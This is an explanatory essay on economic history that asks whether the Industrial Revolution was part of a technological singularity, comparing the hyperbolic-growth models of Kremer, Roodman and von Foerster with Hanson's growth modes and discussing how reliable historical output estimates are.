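# Was the Industrial Revolution Part of a Technological Singularity, and Could AI Free the Workforce from Population Growth?

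## What a singularity is and how economists measure long-run growth

The Industrial Revolution was the change, starting in Britain in the later eighteenth century, from an economy of farms and hand work to one of factories and coal-powered machines. For thousands of years before it, most people lived close to subsistence, the income at which a family can just survive and replace itself. According to *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024), world income per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, to almost fourteen times its 1820 level.

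Some writers describe that change as a technological singularity, or as the start of one that advanced AI will complete. Others deny that anything in economic history was a singularity. World economic growth stopped accelerating at about the time population growth began to slow. Workers have so far come only from families, which take almost twenty years to raise one. AI systems that did the same work would come from chip plants and data centres, so the labour supply might grow as fast as people could build machines. Whether that would restart the acceleration depends partly on what caused it.

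### Four meanings of the word

The word "singularity" entered this subject through a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. The conversation was about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching some singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date in that sentence.

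In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

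Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made the word popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) kept Good's mechanism but emphasized the limits of prediction, arguing that greater-than-human intelligence brings "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. In his view, progress without superhuman intelligence would bring more technical riches than people could absorb, but not a Singularity.

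The fourth meaning is the mathematical one. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because its size grows without limit as x approaches zero, and a growth curve can do the same as it approaches a date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. In a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, David Roodman fitted a curve of the same family to world output since 10,000 BCE. His curve reaches infinity around 2047, though neither he nor anyone else in the debate expects infinite output. We can infer from such a curve that whatever produced the past pattern must stop producing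 it before that date.

The Industrial Revolution was not a singularity in Good's sense, because people designed the steam engines. Nor was it one in Vinge's sense, which requires superhuman intelligence. Von Neumann's wording leaves much more room for judgment, because it doesn't specify how much of human life must change before it no longer counts as continuing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the Singularity has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Among his reasons are technical change that defeated long-range forecasting and an upheaval in nearly every part of life. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, holds that no past transition was a strict singularity, since new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. Shalizi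 and Makrehchi could agree on every statistic of the nineteenth century and still disagree about this, because they use different criteria.

Defining a singularity by economic growth makes the claim easier to test against data. In the looser version of this definition, a singularity is a period in which growth speeds up so much that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. In the strict mathematical version, the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. World output in 1850 was finite, so under the strict version the Industrial Revolution cannot have been the singularity, only part of the approach to it. Under the looser version, it could have been a singularity in its own right, provided that a well-informed forecaster in 1750 who extended the trends of the time would have been badly wrong.

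### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity's doubling time is the number of years it takes to double. If the quantity grows at a steady, modest rate, its doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate, so it doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent and 35 years at 2 percent.

Exponential growth is growth at a steady percentage, so the doubling time never changes. A savings account that pays 1 percent grows exponentially, even though people often use the word to mean "very fast". In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares two quantities that start at 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time. In the hyperbolic case, the growth rate is proportional to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

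| Size | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 32 | 500 | 193.75 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |
| Infinite | never | 200 |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first century. The hyperbolic column cannot extend beyond 200 years, because the infinite series 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to 200.

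Both cases fit into one formula. If Y is output, let it grow by s × Y^(1+B) a year, where s is a constant. With B = 0 the growth rate is the same at every size, and growth is exponential. With B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the table. Values in between also take output to infinity in a finite time, though less abruptly, because each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Ben Garfinkel's sceptical paper *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concentrates on testing B = 1, and rejects it. Roodman replied that the real issue is whether B is above zero, and estimated it at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. At that value each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings still fit into a finite time. Rejecting B = 1 therefore doesn't rule out a singularity, and a rival account in which growth jumps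 from one steady rate to another needs other evidence to support it.

### The Malthusian equation

Total output can double many times while nobody becomes richer. In a Malthusian economy, so called after the English economist Thomas Malthus, extra output leads to extra people, and income per person returns to about subsistence. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a compact version. Output depends on technology A, population L and land X:

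Y = A × L^a × X^(1−a)

Dividing by L gives income per person:

y = A × (X/L)^(1−a)

Here 1−a is the land share, the part of output that landowners would collect if land earned what it added to production. Land per person, X/L, falls as population grows, and income falls with it unless A rises. Kremer then assumes that population grows when y is above the subsistence level and shrinks when y is below it.

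Suppose the land share is one half and 100 million people live at a subsistence income of $400 a year. If technology doubles, income per person jumps to $800 and population starts to grow. By the time there are 200 million people, each has half as much land as before, and income has fallen to about $566. At 400 million, income is back at $400 and population stops growing. Technology has doubled, and population and output have quadrupled, but the typical person is no richer than at the start.

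A land share of one half makes the arithmetic easy, but it is probably too high. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work besides farming. The smaller the land share, the more people a given improvement in technology supports. Population is proportional to technology raised to the power 1/(1−a), so with a land share of one third, doubling technology leads to eight times as many people. Because population in such a world indicates the level of technology, Kremer could study technical progress back to one million BCE mainly from population estimates.

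Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the prediction on societies before 1500 and found that better land and technology had no statistically significant effect on income per person, though historians still argue over the evidence on pre-industrial wages. Even in the equation, income per person rises for as long as technology improves faster than population responds.

### Where the figures for early output come from

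Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Nobody measured it in the year 1 or in 1700, so for early dates economists multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. The income estimate is largely an assumption. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times $400, the figure the economic historian Angus Maddison used for subsistence.

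The population estimates rest on fragmentary evidence such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures nearly everyone uses, wrote of the earlier periods that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Most authorities agree closely, but De Long (1998) remarked in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* that this shows only that the estimates are the same, not that they are correct. The estimates also share sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and Maddison's. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, who drew partly on McEvedy and Jones, and Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Agreement between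 the two datasets is therefore only weak evidence that either is correct.

De Long estimated early incomes from population growth rather than assuming a figure of $400. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that this reflected a Malthusian link and used it to estimate incomes in earlier periods. The resulting estimates, which use no wage or price data from those centuries, have income per person falling from $494 in the year 1000 to $331 in 1300.

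De Long then made a second adjustment, for new goods. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he credited the period since 1800 with a further fourfold gain, which he called somewhat arbitrary. Income per person rises about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000 with that adjustment, compared with about eightfold without it. There is a good case for counting new goods, since few people would accept a modern income if they could buy only what was on sale in 1800. But De Long applied the whole correction after 1800, which partly explains why his preferred series has a sharper break there. The economist Robin Hanson's influential 2000 study relied mainly on De Long's numbers.

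Later data also combine several sources. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward, extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, and goes back to the year 1 with growth rates from Maddison's older database, though the result looks like one continuous line. It is measured in international dollars, which are adjusted for inflation and differences in living costs so that one dollar buys the same amount in any country and year. Even specialists disagree about growth before 1800. In *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, Jan Luiten van Zanden and Jutta Bolt find sustained though very slow growth, whereas the historian Jack Goldstone sees cycles.

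Doubling times show how much this matters. On De Long's figures without the new-goods adjustment, world output took roughly 1,040 years to double after the year 1. The next doublings took about 550, 190, 90, 40, 37, 19 and 15 years, and the last one, ending around 1997, took about 21. This looks like hyperbolic growth that recently faltered. But population took about 1,150 years to double after the year 1 and then about 580, so the early acceleration in output mostly reflects faster population growth. Testing whether output growth sped up before industrialization is therefore largely a test of McEvedy and Jones's population estimates. These series also can't show that early incomes were flat, because the people who built them assumed something close to that from the start.

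### The main positions

Roodman and Kremer argue that growth has led to faster growth for thousands of years, and that industrialisation was one stretch of a single long acceleration. Hanson divides the past into growth modes, eras with a roughly constant doubling time such as hunting, farming and industry, and thinks another jump could follow. Shalizi thinks the singularity already happened and was the Industrial Revolution itself, while Makrehchi thinks no past transition was a singularity. Much of modern growth theory assumes one break, followed by steady growth of around 2 percent a year per person in the richest countries. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, respond that steady growth is a recent anomaly, and that machines able to do people's work, including building more machines, would probably end it.

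## The view that industrialisation was one stretch of a single acceleration

The case for a single acceleration rests on a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. Each cycle starts with a larger population than the last, so it takes less time. On this view, the steam engine needs no special explanation. The world had 170 million people in the year 1 and is usually estimated to have had 720 million in 1750, so it should have been inventing things about four times as fast by then.

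### From the loop to the curve

The number of people matters because any number of them can use the same idea, a property economists call nonrivalry. A sack of grain feeds only one household, but every farm that learns of a better plough design can use it, and the design takes the same work to develop whether ten farmers use it or ten million. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Twice as many people then make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

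This assumption turns the Malthusian equation into a theory of acceleration. In that equation population is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)), where A is technology and 1−a is the land share. In growth rates:

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1−a)

With a land share of one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. Now let technology grow in proportion to population L, with g standing for the inventiveness of one person:

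growth rate of technology = g × L

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

growth rate of population = g × L / (1−a)

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. This result requires both assumptions. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, population would grow exponentially with it. If people invented things but had no more children as a result, technology would grow exponentially and population would not grow.

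Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.01 percent a year. With a land share of one third, population grows by 0.03 percent a year. When the population reaches 200 million, both rates have doubled. The first doubling takes about 1,670 years, the second about 830 and the third about 420. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 3,333 years, which is 1 divided by the starting growth rate of 0.0003. By the same rule, a population growing at 0.5 percent a year would become infinite in 200 years, and one growing at 2 percent would do so in 50.

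### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster reached the same curve by a different route, with no economics in it. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed the reverse for creatures that can communicate. People form coalitions, and a larger coalition does better against nature, so human numbers should grow faster as they rise. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted this formula:

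population = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99

They estimated the exponent from the data and got almost exactly 1, the value for a pure hyperbola. The typical error was about 7 percent. The best-fitting end date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), said they chose 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday.

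On this curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The table compares the formula's results, in billions of people, with the population figures that Kremer used.

| Year | 1960 formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |

The world had about 8.3 billion people when the date arrived, according to INED's *All countries*, which uses United Nations figures and puts population growth at 0.83 percent a year. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion for July.

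The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, even though population growth peaked in 1968. This was because population had risen above the level the formula predicted. In the 1960s it grew at about 2 percent a year, when the formula required only about 1.5 percent. By 1980 it was growing more slowly than the formula required, but the predicted level took another decade or so to catch up.

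Cohen criticises von Foerster for ignoring that people can choose to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that this proposal was the serious point behind the joke. The world average is now 2.23 children per woman.

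The 1960 formula described a pattern but did not identify its cause. It therefore could not show which link in the causal chain would have to break for the pattern to end, or whether anything other than people could keep it going.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer proposed a cause for the acceleration and then tested it. He took 37 periods, the first beginning in 1,000,000 BCE and the last ending in 1990, and compared the population at the start of each with its growth rate over the period. Growth rose by 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the equation requires. If technology had improved independently of population, growth would not have been faster when the population was larger. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, and the pattern also held separately in Europe, China and India.

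Kremer found that larger populations grew faster even before the last two centuries. He used long averages to reduce the effect of plagues and wars. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Random errors in the estimates should not create this pattern. An undercount in one period makes growth into the next look too fast, so such errors would make smaller populations appear to grow faster, the opposite of Kremer's finding.

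The fit is looser than it sounds, though. Kremer's slope implies that the population, 170 million in the year 1, should have reached infinity by about 1120. Population actually grew at roughly half the implied rate over the first millennium, and on such a curve small shortfalls in growth delay the date of infinite population by centuries. In some versions of the regression, the link between population and growth also temporarily loses statistical significance, for example after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

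Kremer argues that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone an idea can reach, however slowly. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. This is his answer to the objection that China and India had large populations but low research output for much of modern history. He also allows that poor people may invent less, but in his model this doesn't slow the long-run acceleration, because population rises only after technology has improved enough to keep income where it was.

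A fair test therefore needs regions that could not exchange ideas. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the land bridges between five regions, which then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If all five began with similar technology and population densities, the largest should have advanced furthest.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
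|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmania had neither boomerangs nor polished stone tools, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of all five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

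This is the best evidence for the first link in the loop because it doesn't depend on a time trend, and anything that has risen through history will correlate with time. But there are only five cases, and larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area may reflect more than the number of inventors. The magnitudes also don't match well. When Kremer set the model to reproduce the Old World's density, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimated density, and it required a value of g/(1−a) about six times as high as his regressions suggest.

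Kremer also asked how much the result depends on the assumption that inventions come in fixed percentages. The economist Charles Jones had proposed a more general rule, in which the existing stock of technology can make new ideas harder or easier to find:

yearly improvement in technology = g × L^ψ × A^φ

Here ψ measures how strongly research responds to the number of people, and φ measures how much existing technology helps research. The simple model sets both to 1. In the general version, the growth rate of population is proportional to L^B, where B = ψ − (1−a)(1−φ). If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so that the same effort brings a shrinking percentage gain, φ is zero and B falls to about two thirds. Growth is still hyperbolic, so ideas can become harder to find without stopping the acceleration if the number of people looking for them grows fast enough. Kremer's direct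 estimates of B for population lie between 0.9 and 1.4.

He also used the general rule to test whether population matters at all, since technology might drive its own growth, with population merely following. To match the historical data with no role for people, φ would have to be about 4, so each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like eightfold.

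### Roodman's curve for output

Roodman applied the same reasoning to output, which he considers a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate than population. He estimated from the data how strongly growth responds to size, and got a B of about 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes about 32 percent less time. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If later doublings kept shortening at that rate, the next four would take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and output would become infinite around 2060.

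Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. It is earlier because the fitted curve grows faster than the actual economy. With B at 0.55, a curve 28 years from infinity must grow at about 6.5 percent a year, whereas an economy that doubles in 19 years grows at about 3.7 percent.

Roodman's Open Philanthropy essay plots the fit on a chart with compressed scales, which turn this type of curve into a straight line. The points lie close to the line from 10,000 BCE onwards, and he describes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as shrinking to "gentle ripples" on a long climb. But the chart makes the fit look closer than it is. His line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Extending the line back through those two points gives about $1.9 trillion for 1820, two and a half times the $741 billion in his data. Because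 the chart covers a 46,000-fold rise in output, that gap takes up less than a tenth of its height.

A smooth line also leaves out wars, plagues and luck, so Roodman built a second version in which random shocks push output up or down and affect everything that follows. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but starting from 2019, the probability that output never explodes was still only 1 in 10^69. This calculation assumes that the equation is right, so it isn't evidence for the equation.

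In twenty histories simulated with the random version, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. When Roodman started from 10,000 BCE, the median date of explosion was 1527. So even if the loop is real, it barely constrains the date of industrialisation. The range around 2047 is narrow because Roodman took into account how large the economy had become by 2019.

Roodman uses a small example to show why growth accelerates. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6. Because every input has tripled,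 output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36.

| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

The third generation and the last column extend his example by the same rules. With technology fixed, the economy doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. With technology included, output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

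The example shows how close explosive growth is to textbook economics. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, people invest output in capital, but technology and labour grow at rates that the economist sets from outside the model. Those fixed rates keep growth steady. When Roodman let output feed back into technology and labour as well, the system became unstable. Births once supplied the link from output to labour. Without them in that role, the example would need some other way to turn output into workers.

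Instability can also make output fall. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, output still took off, but then fell as resources plunged. He interprets the infinity as a warning that growth has no stable path, not as a forecast for 2047. Real innovations take time to spread, and any delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous.

### Why industrialisation might not appear as a break

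Anyone who sees industrialisation as part of a single acceleration has to explain why living standards barely moved for millennia and then rose almost fourteenfold in two centuries. Scott Alexander offered an explanation in a 2019 blog post, Slate Star Codex's *1960*, and credited most of it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The post plots how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. The doubling times fall in a roughly straight line until about 1960, and Alexander writes that the Industrial Revolution "doesn't show up at all."

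Their explanation depends on a simple identity:

growth rate of output = growth rate of population + growth rate of income per person

An economy that grows by 1 percent a year can support 1 percent more people at the same average income, or the same number of people at an average income 1 percent higher. Nearly all growth went into supporting a larger population before industrialisation, but much of it went into raising incomes afterwards. This shift was a transformation for anyone alive at the time, but total output could have stayed on the same path throughout.

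Christiano explains the switch by noting that hyperbolic growth eventually exceeds any fixed limit, including the limit on how fast people can have children. Once technology improves faster than population can respond, the surplus has to go into income. Kremer had already derived a version of this by letting population adjust to income gradually instead of at once. In his model, income per person rose slowly as technology sped up, until people became rich enough to want fewer children. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a later model in the same tradition, which also generates thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise. A sudden change in income per person is therefore compatible with a single underlying process.

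Whether total output stayed on its path is less certain. Income growth added to population growth instead of replacing it, because population growth also accelerated, from about 0.6 percent a year in the early nineteenth century to 2 percent in the 1960s. Before industry, output and population had risen more or less together. If population then kept to its old curve while income per person took off, output must have risen above its own old curve. Christiano and Alexander can be right only approximately, on a chart where a factor of two is hardly visible.

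The line looks more continuous than we can tell from the early data. Before 1800, the output series is mostly population multiplied by an assumed income, so the absence of a break means only that a population curve meets an output curve around that date. Alexander labels his post very speculative and concedes that the idea "depends on eyeballing a lot of graphs" after odd transformations and the removal of outliers. In his graphs, the hyperbolic pattern is weaker for Britain, where industrialisation began, than for the world.

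### What would make industrialisation part of a singularity

If Roodman, Kremer and Christiano are right, the Industrial Revolution was not a separate singularity. The rapid growth of the nineteenth century would have followed the earlier trend, and a forecaster in 1750 who knew the correct curve would have expected it. Evidence for continuity therefore counts as much against Shalizi's position as against that of the economists who see a single break followed by steady growth.

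For this view to hold, the curve would have to be visible in data from before industrialisation. If a hyperbola fits the whole record only because the last three centuries dominate it, the fit shows only that industrial growth accelerated, which nobody disputes. This is a real risk, because Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population data through 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. Before then, growth was roughly exponential at first and then gradually sped up. When Roodman's model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its simulations.

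For the view to hold, the cause must be continuous too. The loop explains industrialisation only if inventions increased because there were more potential inventors. If something else, such as the scientific method or better-protected property, made each person much more inventive around 1800, then in Kremer's terms g jumped, and the smooth curve is partly a coincidence. Kremer considers such a jump plausible. He finds no break in 1800 in the full data, but can find one if he leaves out the decades after 1960.

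Even an unbroken acceleration up to 1960 would not be enough to make industrialisation part of a singularity. In the mathematical sense, a singularity is the point a curve is heading towards, and this curve is no longer heading towards one. Growth that speeds up for twelve thousand years and then levels off for good has the shape of a long S, with industrialisation on its steep part. Calling industrialisation an early stage of a singularity is therefore partly a prediction that something will again turn extra output into extra inventors, as births once did. Alexander suggests AI, since money could then buy researchers directly.

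## The view that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity in its own right

World output may have grown at one slow, steady rate for thousands of years and then switched to a much faster one, rather than accelerating all along. The Industrial Revolution would then meet the looser definition of a singularity by itself, because earlier growth would have given no sign of it. Hanson holds this view and thinks such a switch has happened more than once. Shalizi also calls the Industrial Revolution a singularity, but he doesn't use growth figures.

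### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) estimated how fast each growth mode grew and how abruptly one gave way to the next. The numbers below come from the version dated 3 May 2000, which a substantially newer version replaced that October.

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most come from De Long's preferred series, which includes the fourfold credit for new goods since 1800. Before 10,000 BCE, he substituted population estimates based largely on genetics, with about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The geneticists concluded only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" in that period, so their evidence is compatible with a steady hunting mode but hardly establishes one. Hanson's preferred fit has three economic modes, and he added the growth of animal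 brains as a reference point for what came before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

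The last row's figures, a doubling time of 6.3 years and a date of 2020 for when industry began to dominate, follow from the way Hanson combined the modes. They look wrong at first because world output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and few people would say that industry began to dominate in 2020.

The simplest way to combine the growth modes is to add them. A small, fast-growing sector can then have little effect on total growth for a long time. If it starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, it takes about 150 years to match the rest, and after the first 50 it still adds less than 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. But simple addition made the switch to industry more abrupt than it was in the data. To fit the gradual speed-up, Hanson added a fourth mode that doubled every 58 years from 1730, which he labelled with two question marks.

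He preferred a formula that lets the data determine how abrupt each switch was:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a measures how far the new mode replaces the old. When a is 1, the formula is plain addition. When a is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so the switch is instant. When a is near zero, the economy's growth rate drifts slowly from the old mode's rate to the new one's. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farm equipment.

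The transition to industry took fewer years than the transition to farming, but it was slower relative to the doubling time of the new growth mode. With these values, the new mode's weight in the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent for farming, and about 430 years for industry. That is fewer than three doublings at the farming rate, compared with almost seventy at the industrial rate.

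The slow transition also explains the gap between 6.3 and 15 years. In this fit, the world was only halfway between the modes in 2020, and its doubling time would not fall to seven years until the 2230s. Nobody has observed the 6.3-year mode. Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned it in a March 2000 mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, doubting that industry could sustain such a pace and asking how farming could still be the larger part of the economy. Hanson accepts that on this fit much of the non-farm economy must belong to the "old" mode. He suggests that the new mode might be science, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, but this makes the mode harder to identify and so harder to test.

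World output has grown more slowly since 2000 than the preferred fit implies. The fit gives a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000, falling to 12.5 by 2020, but output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to Open Philanthropy. Adjusting for new goods at De Long's average rate would shorten that to about 16 years, which is still longer than the fit implies.

### Each switch as a singularity

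In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by rapid and uneven change. He counted the transitions to farming and to industry as singularities and, more speculatively, two earlier ones that began the growth of brains and of the hunting economy. Each transition took less time than one doubling under the previous mode of growth. He excluded inventions such as writing and computers because they barely changed the growth rate of their era.

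By this definition, the Industrial Revolution has a good claim to being a singularity. A forecaster in 1750 who extrapolated growth from the farming mode would have expected world output to rise by about a fifth by 2000. One who noticed that the doubling time had already fallen to about a century would have expected it to rise less than sixfold. In Roodman's data, output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019 alone. Only a forecaster who already believed in something like Roodman's curve would have come close, and whether the early data support that curve is a separate question. Roodman has complained that Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, never systematically measures how well its models fit the data.

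The claim about farming is weaker because the evidence is poorer, as Hanson acknowledges. His description of the switch to farming has also changed. It was sharp in the 2000 fit, but a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, describes it as about as smooth as the switch to industry, with growth speeding up from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. Hanson cites archaeological findings against a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. These may support the newer description, but a transition lasting 95,000 years is different from the one he fitted in 2000.

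### The extrapolation to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next switch will resemble earlier ones. The three speed-ups in the table are about 150, 250 and 145 times. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each speed-up gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calculates that at the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the first six years after the change became noticeable than in the previous two million years. Even if the economy doubled only every two years, a growth mode that lasted for twenty doublings would end after forty years.

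To estimate when the next growth mode might arrive, Hanson assumed that each mode produces a similar number of doublings. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, but it didn't. Only the sixteen doublings of brain size gave a date still in the future, 2072. Hanson also tried counting industry's doublings from 2020, when it comes to dominate, which moved the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. This keeps all three dates in the future, but it depends on counting from a crossover that nobody can observe.

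The predicted speed has also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 announcement, Hanson (1998) expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. A later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, puts it at seven to sixteen days.

| Version | Next doubling time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000, modes added | 0.05 to 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
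| May 2000, preferred fit | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |
| *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* | 7 to 16 days | within about 70 years |
| 2008 | a week to a month | overdue, or around 2075 |

The two fits of May 2000 describe the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, yet one allows a doubling time of four years and the other rules out anything above 2.3 weeks. The precision therefore comes from the choice of formula. The 2008 range has a further problem, because Hanson combined a current doubling time of 15 years with speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, which gives three weeks to three months. Getting down to a week requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time, which has not been observed.

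Three past cases are too few to support a narrow range for the next speed-up. If every speed-up is an independent draw from one distribution, as Hanson assumes, the chance that a fourth falls between the lowest and highest of the first three is only one half. If we leave out brains, which are not an economy, two cases remain, and the chance that the next falls between them is one third.

As a check, Hanson refit both models using only data up to 1900. The version with added modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, against 37-fold in his data, though part of that 37 presumably comes from De Long's credit for new goods. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. Its industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as in the fit to the full data, but it put the crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates are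 less reliable than the growth rates. The check gives some support to the idea of a distinct industrial mode, but that mode was well under way by 1900, and predicting its continuation is much easier than predicting the arrival of a new one.

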